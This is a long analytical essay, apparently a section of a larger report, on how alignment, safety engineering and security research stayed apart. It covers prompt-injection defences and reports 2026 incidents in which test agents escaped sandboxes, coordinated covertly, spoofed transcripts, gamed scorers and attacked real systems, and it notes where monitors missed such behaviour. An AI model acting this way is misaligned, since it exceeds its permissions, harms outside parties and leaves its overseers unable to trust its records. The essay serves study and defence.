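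Two incidents that Robinson mentions are harder to classify. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, a detailed Hebrew account of his essay, describes a model in training that got round limits on its internet access. A monitor alerted staff but failed to shut the model off automatically. Because the warning reached staff, this looks like a faulty safeguard rather than structural secrecy. In the other incident, Anthropic had admitted that wrong settings accidentally disabled some of its protections. Structural secrecy would fit if one team was relying on protections that another team had unknowingly switched off, but it could also have been an ordinary slip.

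The comparison with NASA also calls for caution because Robinson complained of nearly the opposite problem. NASA had many layers of formal review, and the engineers Vaughan studied lost information while following procedure. Robinson blamed recent mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", as quoted in The Straits Times. A company with loose procedures may spread news quickly and still give nobody the job of acting on it. So far, structural secrecy is a plausible hypothesis about AI companies, and testing it would require internal records of who knew what and when.

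### Pressure to move fast

Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when it finds them. The Indian Express describes the method similarly in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Robinson told WBOI that the method had worked well for chatbots. A chatbot's mistakes are usually small, and the company can correct them in the next version. Agents act in the world, and he thought they had come to need much more care within a few months.

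In the essay he argued that trial and error all but guarantees an occasional failure. A sum with invented numbers shows why. If each launch carries an independent 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in twelve launches (the number whose safety reports Robinson oversaw) is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{12} \approx 0.46.$$

A company can accept that figure if every failure is recoverable. Robinson worried about an irreversible loss of control, after which there might be no second attempt. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports. In the WBOI interview he described an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, but the flight is still safe because other checks catch the mistake. In a passage that Tom's Hardware quoted in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson wrote that AI companies work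 with "far less redundancy and rigor than this".

Frequent launches help keep disciplines apart because bringing in an unfamiliar one takes time. A nuclear safety engineer would need weeks to learn how a model is trained before she could say anything useful, and by then the company might be preparing its next launch, so it is quicker to ask someone already on the team. Robinson said the pace also made it next to impossible to change the company's thinking from within, according to Tom's Hardware.

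Robinson's testimony deserves weight because he was criticising arrangements he had helped to write. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and manages severe risks. Leike had made a similar complaint two years earlier from a technical post. But both men were leaving, and satisfied employees seldom write publicly about such matters. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. Robinson also did not show that specialists from other industries would have prevented any particular incident. He attributed the mistakes to working habits, which new colleagues might have picked up too.

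Commercial pressure also came too late to have started the separation, since the researchers writing about superintelligence in 2012 had no products to launch. The pressure to launch quickly better explains why the gap has lasted at companies that could easily afford to close it.

### The case for separation

Some distance between the fields may have been worth having. Alignment researchers study problems that the older disciplines never had to face, and one of them is that the object under test may know it. Engineers often argue from clean tests. If a system completes $n$ independent tests without failing, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

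$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can claim a failure rate below about one in a thousand, but only if the system behaves in use as it did in the tests. A valve cannot detect that it is being tested, but AI models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently afterwards, as Robinson warned in the essay. In that case, the 3,000 tests would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in use.

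Containment has a similar limit. In the WBOI interview, Robinson asked what happens if a model is better at getting out of a sandbox than people are at keeping it in. At that point, he said, the model has to want to do the right thing. Airport baggage systems don't pose this problem. So the second of the changes he called urgent was a new science of making models choose safely when nobody is watching. Robinson is one of the sharpest recent critics of AI companies for neglecting other fields, but he also thinks those fields lack part of the answer.

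Specialisation also helped the research. Machine learning researchers tried ideas and discarded most of them as they developed the practice of training models on human judgements. They would have run far fewer experiments if each had needed a safety case. The experiments also posed little danger in 2017, when a typical one involved a simulated robot learning to do a backflip.

A third argument is that older methods assume a system that stays the same. This is a fair criticism of methods that give each component a fixed probability of failure, but security engineers have always dealt with opponents who change tactics, and systems safety engineers study organisations whose staff gradually drift from the written procedure. How well hazard analysis transfers to AI is a separate and partly open question.

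Together, these arguments justify a separate research field. They are weaker reasons to separate the work at a company that runs powerful agents, where someone has to configure the network and decide who responds to alarms. Those are ordinary engineering jobs, and they matter more while alignment is unsolved. Merging the fields completely would also have drawbacks, including the risk that paperwork would take time away from research.

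### The older fields' share

The older disciplines did little to close the gap, as the systems safety engineer's complaint about colleagues suggests. Many specialists regarded superintelligence as science fiction, and they had an easy reason not to read further because much of the early writing on it was by people without academic posts.

Safety standards also gave engineers little professional reason to learn how to make AI safe. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, listed using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" for all but the least demanding safety functions. This was sound advice for someone designing an emergency shutdown system in 2010, but it also meant that a safety engineer could satisfy the standard by keeping AI out. Meanwhile, companies that the standard didn't cover continued to build AI.

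In *Managing the Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Paul Salmon and nine colleagues found little evidence that their discipline, human factors, was influencing the development of AGI, and they broadly agreed that AGI could threaten human existence. They proposed remedies that included working with developers and publishing where other disciplines would read the results. Human factors researchers could have started both without being invited.

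## Attackers and threat models

Researchers who study a model's behaviour without a security engineer's threat model can spend years defending against an attack that nobody has reason to carry out, while easier attacks still work. Something close to this happened in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning model err. Few of those researchers worked on alignment, but they similarly wanted a trained model to behave well on inputs its developers had not foreseen.

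### Adversarial examples

In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Many proposed defences followed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that well over fifty papers used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image $x$ with correct label $y$ and may add a change $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$. The attacker's best move, $\delta^{*}$, is the permitted change that maximises the penalty on the classifier's output, as in the earlier worst-case formula. Researchers scored a defence by how often the classifier still labelled $x+\delta^{*}$ correctly.

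Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker had to make invisible changes to an image that someone else had picked, and could not find a convincing one. Somebody streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright detector, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer writes the message from scratch instead of altering one that someone else picked. Many papers imagined an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but knocking the sign over is easier. The cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs also blow down in the wind.

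Some defences probably made systems less secure, because many raised the error rate on ordinary images, and an attacker can submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for a standard set of handwritten digits. When they changed only the background of each image, leaving the digit readable to a person, the defended model got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle typically caused an error within six tries and required no knowledge of the model. Other researchers had already shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported, even under the standard rules.

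Gilmer and colleagues noted that this literature had developed mostly without close ties to older work on spam filters, malware detection and network intrusion, where researchers had studied real attackers for years. They recommended that anyone claiming to improve security name at least one real system to which the rules apply. Otherwise, researchers could present the work as basic research on machine learning.

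One of the paper's own authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of it. He thought that the error rate on ordinary images was a poor guide to security as well, because attackers care less about how many errors exist than about how easily they can find and repeat one. The right trade-off depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose that a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by $a$ percentage points and lowers it on malicious inputs by $b$. The defence is worth having if the share of inputs that come from attackers exceeds

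$$q=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With invented figures of $a=6$ and $b=54$, the threshold is 10%. For one real defence, it was 7.1%. Someone then has to estimate how many attackers there are and whether they attack as the researchers assumed, which is what threat modelling is for.

### Looking for the attackers

The usual way to find $\delta^{*}$ is to compute gradients, which show how to alter each pixel to increase the model's error. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that actual attackers use much simpler tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which had classified some 9,000 web pages with low confidence in July 2022 alone. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset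 of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

They also described Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers, not all of which use machine learning. The outer layers block large-scale attacks, including the repeated queries that many published attacks rely on. The detector also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may never learn why a message was caught. An attack that works in a laboratory on a model tested on its own might not reach the model in this system.

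Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, but a 2021 contest suggests that this omits important factors, such as the attacker's time. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal paid by the page might well prefer the third-place team's method.

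Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on attacks against machine learning, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Because these were security conferences, the separation between machine learning and security researchers can't fully explain the neglect of real attackers. It was partly due to a gap between academics and the people who run defences.

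The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also included only phishing pages that the detector had been unsure about. A fully successful attack might have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have been in the sample.

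Other researchers made similar complaints. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) counted more than 2,300 papers on the security of machine learning in six years, yet almost 90% of organisations in a survey said they were not equipped to protect their models. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues) pointed out that most research examined models in isolation and called for analysis of the whole product. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) compared the threat models behind the six most studied attacks with how people use AI in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the original complaint for software that detects network intruders, saying that there is no concrete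 evidence of a real attacker using gradients.

### Prompt injection

Language models brought prompt injection, a threat that is much easier to connect to real products. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, as in Rescorla's example of the malicious email. The hidden text doesn't have to resemble anything in particular, so the old limit on the size of the change no longer applies.

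NIST, the US standards agency, describes agent hijacking as a new form of an "age-old" computer security problem. The same problem affected databases when programs pasted whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a command. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. But a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and has to infer which parts are instructions.

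### Training and filtering

Some defences aim to stop the model from following injected instructions. Developers can collect examples of these instructions and train the model to carry on with the user's task when it encounters them. The program around the model can also mark untrusted passages, a technique called spotlighting, and a separate filter can scan incoming text and block whatever looks like an attack. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) classes such techniques as probabilistic because they make a successful attack less likely without ruling it out.

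Suppose that a filter stops 99% of attempts. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

If a defense fails against 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. That failure rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* cites it from tests against an attacker who combined several known techniques, and says it still represents a meaningful risk.

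But real attempts are not independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for one, ten and a hundred attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) has comparable figures for two later models, and VentureBeat has them for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The last column below shows the success rate we would expect if attempts were independent, calculated from the rate for a single attempt. The tests differed, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

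| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The attackers did worse than independence predicts in every row. The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. If the chance of success $p$ varies between situations, then

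$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^n\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^n .$$

As an extreme case, suppose 47% of attempts succeed in one situation out of ten and none succeed in the other nine. The average success rate is 4.7%, as for Opus 4.5, but the attacker never succeeds in more than 10% of situations, however many attempts they make.

Dependence can also help attackers. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so the hundredth may be far better than the first. NIST recommends that tests adapt to the system and allow repeated attempts. An attack that works once may also work against everyone who uses the same model. If 1,000 companies each had an independent 1% chance of a breach, about ten would be breached, but if they all relied on the same filter, there might be no breaches for months and then hundreds in a day.

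Resistance had improved a good deal by July 2026. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, according to Schneier on Security, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the earlier formula for clean tests, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and it provides little evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

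A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but the attack success rate in the graphical interface was 78.6%, and still 57.1% with extra safeguards. In an earlier public contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and according to NIST every model failed at least once. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

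### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The other approach is to assume that some attacks will deceive the model and design the system so that a deceived model cannot do serious harm. Security engineers call the underlying principle least privilege, meaning that each part of a system gets only the powers its job requires.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains how two 2025 designs, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, apply the principle. Both build on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split the work between two models, and add information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of a meeting in the morning's email and put it in the calendar. In simplified form, the system works as follows.

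1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the emails, and decides which tools to use.
2. The program fetches the emails and labels them untrusted.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns a date.
4. The program labels the date untrusted too, because it came from untrusted text.
5. Before each action, the program checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow an untrusted date in the calendar but forbid sending mail to an address that came from untrusted text.

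An email containing an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger may deceive the quarantined model completely. But that model can only return a value, so the worst the email can do is put the wrong date in the calendar.

A little algebra shows how this differs from a filter. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt deceives the model, and let $q$ be the chance that the system leaves a deceived model able to do a particular kind of harm. If attempts are independent, the chance of that harm after $n$ attempts is

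$$q\,\big[1-(1-p)^n\big].$$

Training and filtering reduce $p$, but a patient attacker can make up for a small $p$ with a large $n$. If the design makes $q$ zero, the number of attempts no longer matters.

CaMeL and FIDES report strong results on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, but *The LLMbda Calculus* lists reasons not to trust such designs fully. Their guarantees cover only the information flows that the program tracks, which are rarely all of them. For example, an attacker may learn one bit of a secret from whether a program finishes or hangs, a small version of the leak Lampson described in 1973. Leaking a single bit is usually tolerable. A bigger concern is that developers loosen the rules to keep the system usable, and a reviewer has to examine every exception.

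There is pressure to loosen the strict separation between untrusted data and an agent's decisions because it rules out some tasks people want agents to do. A user who says "deal with whatever my manager's email asks for" wants the email's contents to decide what the agent does next, which strict separation forbids. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several compromises. Some systems let untrusted data through and block only specific dangerous actions. Others use detailed permissions, written either by people or by another language model working from the user's request. Using a model to write the permissions reintroduces a component that can make mistakes.

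Policies can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that an agent may combine harmless operations into an unsafe sequence, and that false information planted in its memory may persist into later sessions. Checking each action in isolation would probably miss both problems.

By 2026, companies were combining the two approaches. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting and a detection tool as well as FIDES. This makes sense because privilege limits are better suited to preventing severe, well-defined harms, such as sending mail to strangers, and do little about a misleading summary. The test results suggest that developers who only train the model to behave are neglecting the defence that holds up best against repeated attempts. They don't show that involving security engineers earlier would have prevented any particular breach.

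### Treating safety and security together

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that anyone managing AI risks should explicitly consider both accidents and attacks. Their main reason was that safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, can themselves be attacked. They also found that Meta's report on its Llama 2 model used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about the security of AI. This is a crude measure, since a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security". A US National Science Foundation programme also separated the two, funding research on safe learning systems but explicitly excluding research on securing them against adversaries.

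Qi and colleagues argued that breaking a chatbot's refusals is a security failure regardless of how useful the resulting answer is, because refusal is a property the system is supposed to have. They were replying to critics who thought it unimportant that a chatbot could be tricked into explaining how to build a bomb, since the explanations were naive. They added that studying such failures early could help researchers prepare for more capable models. Gilmer and colleagues had criticized research on abstract games of this sort, but the abstraction is easier to defend here, because anyone who wants forbidden help from a chatbot has to get past its refusals, whereas a vandal at a road junction can cause harm without manipulating pixels.

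Qi and colleagues also acknowledged that the two aims can conflict. Training a classifier on worst-case inputs often makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. A hidden watermark helps readers recognise AI-generated text as long as nobody tries to remove the mark, but a security evaluator may reject the scheme because a determined forger can remove it. Lin and colleagues likewise recommend testing and monitoring for both accidents and attacks. Teams that do so will have to decide which threat model applies before they can interpret the results.

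A sceptic could reply that security methods assume that the attacker is separate from the system and that engineers can patch a flaw once they find it, and that neither assumption holds for trained models. The point about patching is largely correct. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and training it to resist one malicious input may leave it vulnerable to similar ones. Still, security engineers often have to protect systems they cannot repair, and they can limit a system's privileges without repairing it.

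The assumption that the attacker is separate from the model is a bigger problem. FIDES and similar designs trust the planning model because it never reads the attacker's text. If training had given the planner an aim of its own, the system would still treat its instructions as trusted, and the labels would offer no protection. A sandbox and restricted permissions would still help because they do not depend on the planner's good behaviour, although agents have already broken out of test environments. Some jobs also require dangerous permissions. An agent that administers a company's servers must be able to change them, so a security engineer can narrow its access and keep backups but cannot remove every power it might misuse.

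## The agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained access to real systems during tests built by an outside evaluator. Both companies have since published long accounts. These incidents are probably the best public evidence on whether separating the fields contributes to failures, because each involved a model's behaviour, a weak barrier and a slow human response.

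OpenAI gave its account in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software packages from a server on OpenAI's own network, much like the program-repairing agent in the earlier example. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in that server, then entered Hugging Face using credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

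An experimental model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers but was running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped it

The first signs came in May, two months before the attack, when agents working on training tasks started leaving notes for one another on the package server. OpenAI had given them a shared login, so they could do this without exploiting a flaw. The table shows what staff noticed and how they responded, according to OpenAI's report.

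| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After the package server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | They rebuilt the server and closed the known flaws, and testing resumed on 7 July |
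| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had stored | They stopped ExploitGym, contacted Hugging Face and confirmed the link |

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the hardest to explain, because the responders had already worked out that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the decision. One guess is that the alert looked like a sign that the test was working. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe networks, and it takes somebody who knows the task to tell the assigned target from the company's own machines. The agents had taken control of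 the server on 26 June, but staff didn't discover this until 5 July.

OpenAI also writes that when staff were repairing the server on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Yet an internal team had seen an agent using it in late May, and responders had come across it again on 27 June. This looks like what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, because the warning was split between groups.

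The gap was not necessarily between disciplines. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team that noticed the board in May worked on alignment, security or something else. Staff may have failed to pass the news up within a single department, which could happen even if everyone there had trained in both fields. It is also unclear whether the leaders would have acted on the news. They presumably knew by 5 July that agents had seized a server, and testing restarted two days later.

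It is also unclear who had the power to stop the run. In June the on-call staff only "advised" that it could continue, which suggests that the decision was someone else's to make. Responders had that power by 20 July, when they blocked ExploitGym from running at all. Five days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the experimental model.

The discovery was partly luck. Agents attacking OpenAI's own network triggered the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. But Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, so someone would probably have made the connection eventually.

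### What the models had learned

To an alignment researcher, the incident is a case of reward hacking. No model has ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and some of them may be impossible. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

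Agents that can't finish a task also work on it for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the board. The figure of 47 therefore combines the effect of being unable to finish a task with the effect of spending more time on it. Either way, cutting the tasks that nobody had shown to be solvable would have removed most of what the agents discussed.

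Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It got into the hidden files and copied the answer, and the scorer gave it credit. In another task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the interface had no control for this. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and the scorer again rewarded it. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the runs that produced the experimental model.

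Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a direct test of whether rewarding such cheating makes break-outs more likely. Researchers trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack both internal and outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models misbehaved to the same degree. However, a language model generated the simulated systems' responses, so the results may not carry over fully to real networks.

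The experimental model had also trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI fixed the known flaws on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board by a different method.

This is the most specific reason to think that the fields needed each other. Closing the hole often ends a security incident, because the intruder then has to find another way in. Here the intruder was an AI agent that was still inside, and training had taught it to look for holes. An alignment researcher who had read the training transcripts could have warned the responders that a patch would not be enough. However, someone with no background in either field could have pointed out that OpenAI could switch the agent off.

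### Separate lessons, shared alarms

OpenAI's report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. In the security chapter, OpenAI warns that criminals may copy the agents' methods and that defenders need several independent controls. The alignment chapter covers reward hacking, persistence and unsanctioned communication between agents. A security engineer could read only the first chapter and not learn that impossible tasks had led agents to look for a way out.

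The plan for preventing a repeat combines the two subjects, mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's written reasoning and its actions and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI already had such monitors, but used them mostly on models writing code inside the company rather than on research runs. The company now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools.

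The monitors will alert security and research staff together, with a target of 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. OpenAI expects safety, security and research staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes of being paged that an alert is a false positive. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

This rule shifts the burden of proof by making an unexplained alert a reason to stop. It might still not have changed the decision on 27 June, because the responders did find an explanation. They correctly traced the scanning to a hacking test, but misjudged how much it mattered. Paging a researcher alongside them would help if the researcher knew that agents on hopeless tasks had been looking for a way out since May, but someone would have had to tell the researcher that too.

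OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring after learning exactly what to look for. An alarm also only helps if someone acts on it, as the alerts of 27 June and 5 July showed.

The chapter on incident response comes nearest to admitting a problem of coordination. In it, OpenAI writes that agents' behaviour may "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that responding can take expertise from the alignment, safety, security and post-training teams (post-training is the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour). The company will now define

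- which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents
- which teams must take part in the response
- who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and restart.

These questions may well have been unsettled before July, since the report also acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The plan is good evidence of what OpenAI now thinks it needs, but it is weaker evidence of what went wrong, because companies commonly rewrite their procedures after a serious incident, including procedures that had little to do with it.

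### What the outside reviewers could see

Two outside organisations examined the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be misaligned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

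OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that prove success on a task. But they assumed that the scorer would also check the transcript and disqualify any agent that had obtained a code by cheating, so they went on to attack another company to get round that check. According to the reviewers, OpenAI had not built the check, and the agents could have submitted the codes and passed.

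If agents are looking for the answers, defenders can move those somewhere safer, but if agents are trying to learn how the scorer works, anything that might reveal it becomes a target. A security engineer drawing up a threat model would need an alignment researcher to explain why agents might go after such things.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained this spoofing, all of it small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs shown to its scorers and monitors, so an accurate record may have survived elsewhere. Alignment researchers rely on transcripts as evidence about a model, but whether anyone could have tampered with them is a security question.

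The review covers the staff's decisions in much less depth. OpenAI set the review's scope as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the May events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the company's investigation and its plans for improvement. The outside reviewers did not check why the run continued on 27 June or what the team that saw the board in May did next. Every entry about OpenAI's staff in the table above relies on OpenAI's own account.

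OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, although Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. They also say they had thought about how harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future, but they stand by their claims.

That week, Jackson and Ford (2026) argued in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the activity from late May onwards. They found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its contents. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, published the same week, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI's report contained little reflection on decision making or safety culture. Both complaints are fair as far as the published documents go. A technical report can explain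 in detail how an agent got from one machine to another without explaining why the person watching let it continue.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. All three happened during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The test instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox.

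Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that layer failed, there was no backup, because Anthropic had not set explicit limits in the instructions, had no process for verifying that the sandbox was sealed and had no monitor that could step in during a test.

One intrusion into real systems also went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access, but missed some. In August, while assembling records for METR, staff found the intrusion, a fourth incident that dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

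Anthropic's diagnosis changed as it investigated. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. At the end of August it blamed an operational security failure and two alignment problems. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its July view and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

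The incident that changed its view most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python packages. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the machines leaked credentials that the model then used to get into a real database.

Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the same model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original transcript, the model had clearly made that judgement in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers then restarted the model from points in the transcript and added stronger hints that the internet was real. At one of these points, the hints raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged the possibility from about 11% to 88%, yet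 its behaviour hardly changed. The model abandoned its original route to the upload only when a message stated outright that it was on the live internet, and even then, in 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

A security engineer who had read only the July report would have fixed the connection and closed the case. Anthropic believes that sealing the environments as intended would have prevented all four incidents, but this fix would have left in use a model that keeps attacking despite strong evidence that its targets are real. Sealing also can't be used for tests that need the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where it had internet access by design.

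Asking whether the cause was security or alignment is therefore not very useful, because the harm required both failures:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{connection open}) \times P(\text{model attacks} \mid \text{connection open}).$$

In one simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Suppose, for illustration, that one test in a hundred has an open connection. Replacing Mythos 5 with a newer model would then lower the chance of harm per test from 0.8% to 0.3%. Keeping Mythos 5 but catching nine in ten open connections would lower it to 0.08%, and doing both would lower it to 0.03%. Anthropic is cautious about the simulated results because the models correctly said that nothing in the simulation was real.

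Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. These tests suggest a weakness in shared alarms such as OpenAI's. If a company relies on one kind of monitor to page three teams at once, no team will be paged about anything that monitor misses.

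Anthropic now asks its outside testers to follow practices that draw on both fields. Testers should verify the network settings before every test and, under close supervision, have the model try to escape. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look elsewhere for one, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the environment, which may be false. Security engineers would recognize the first two practices, but the last two depend on knowing how models behave.

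### The April effort

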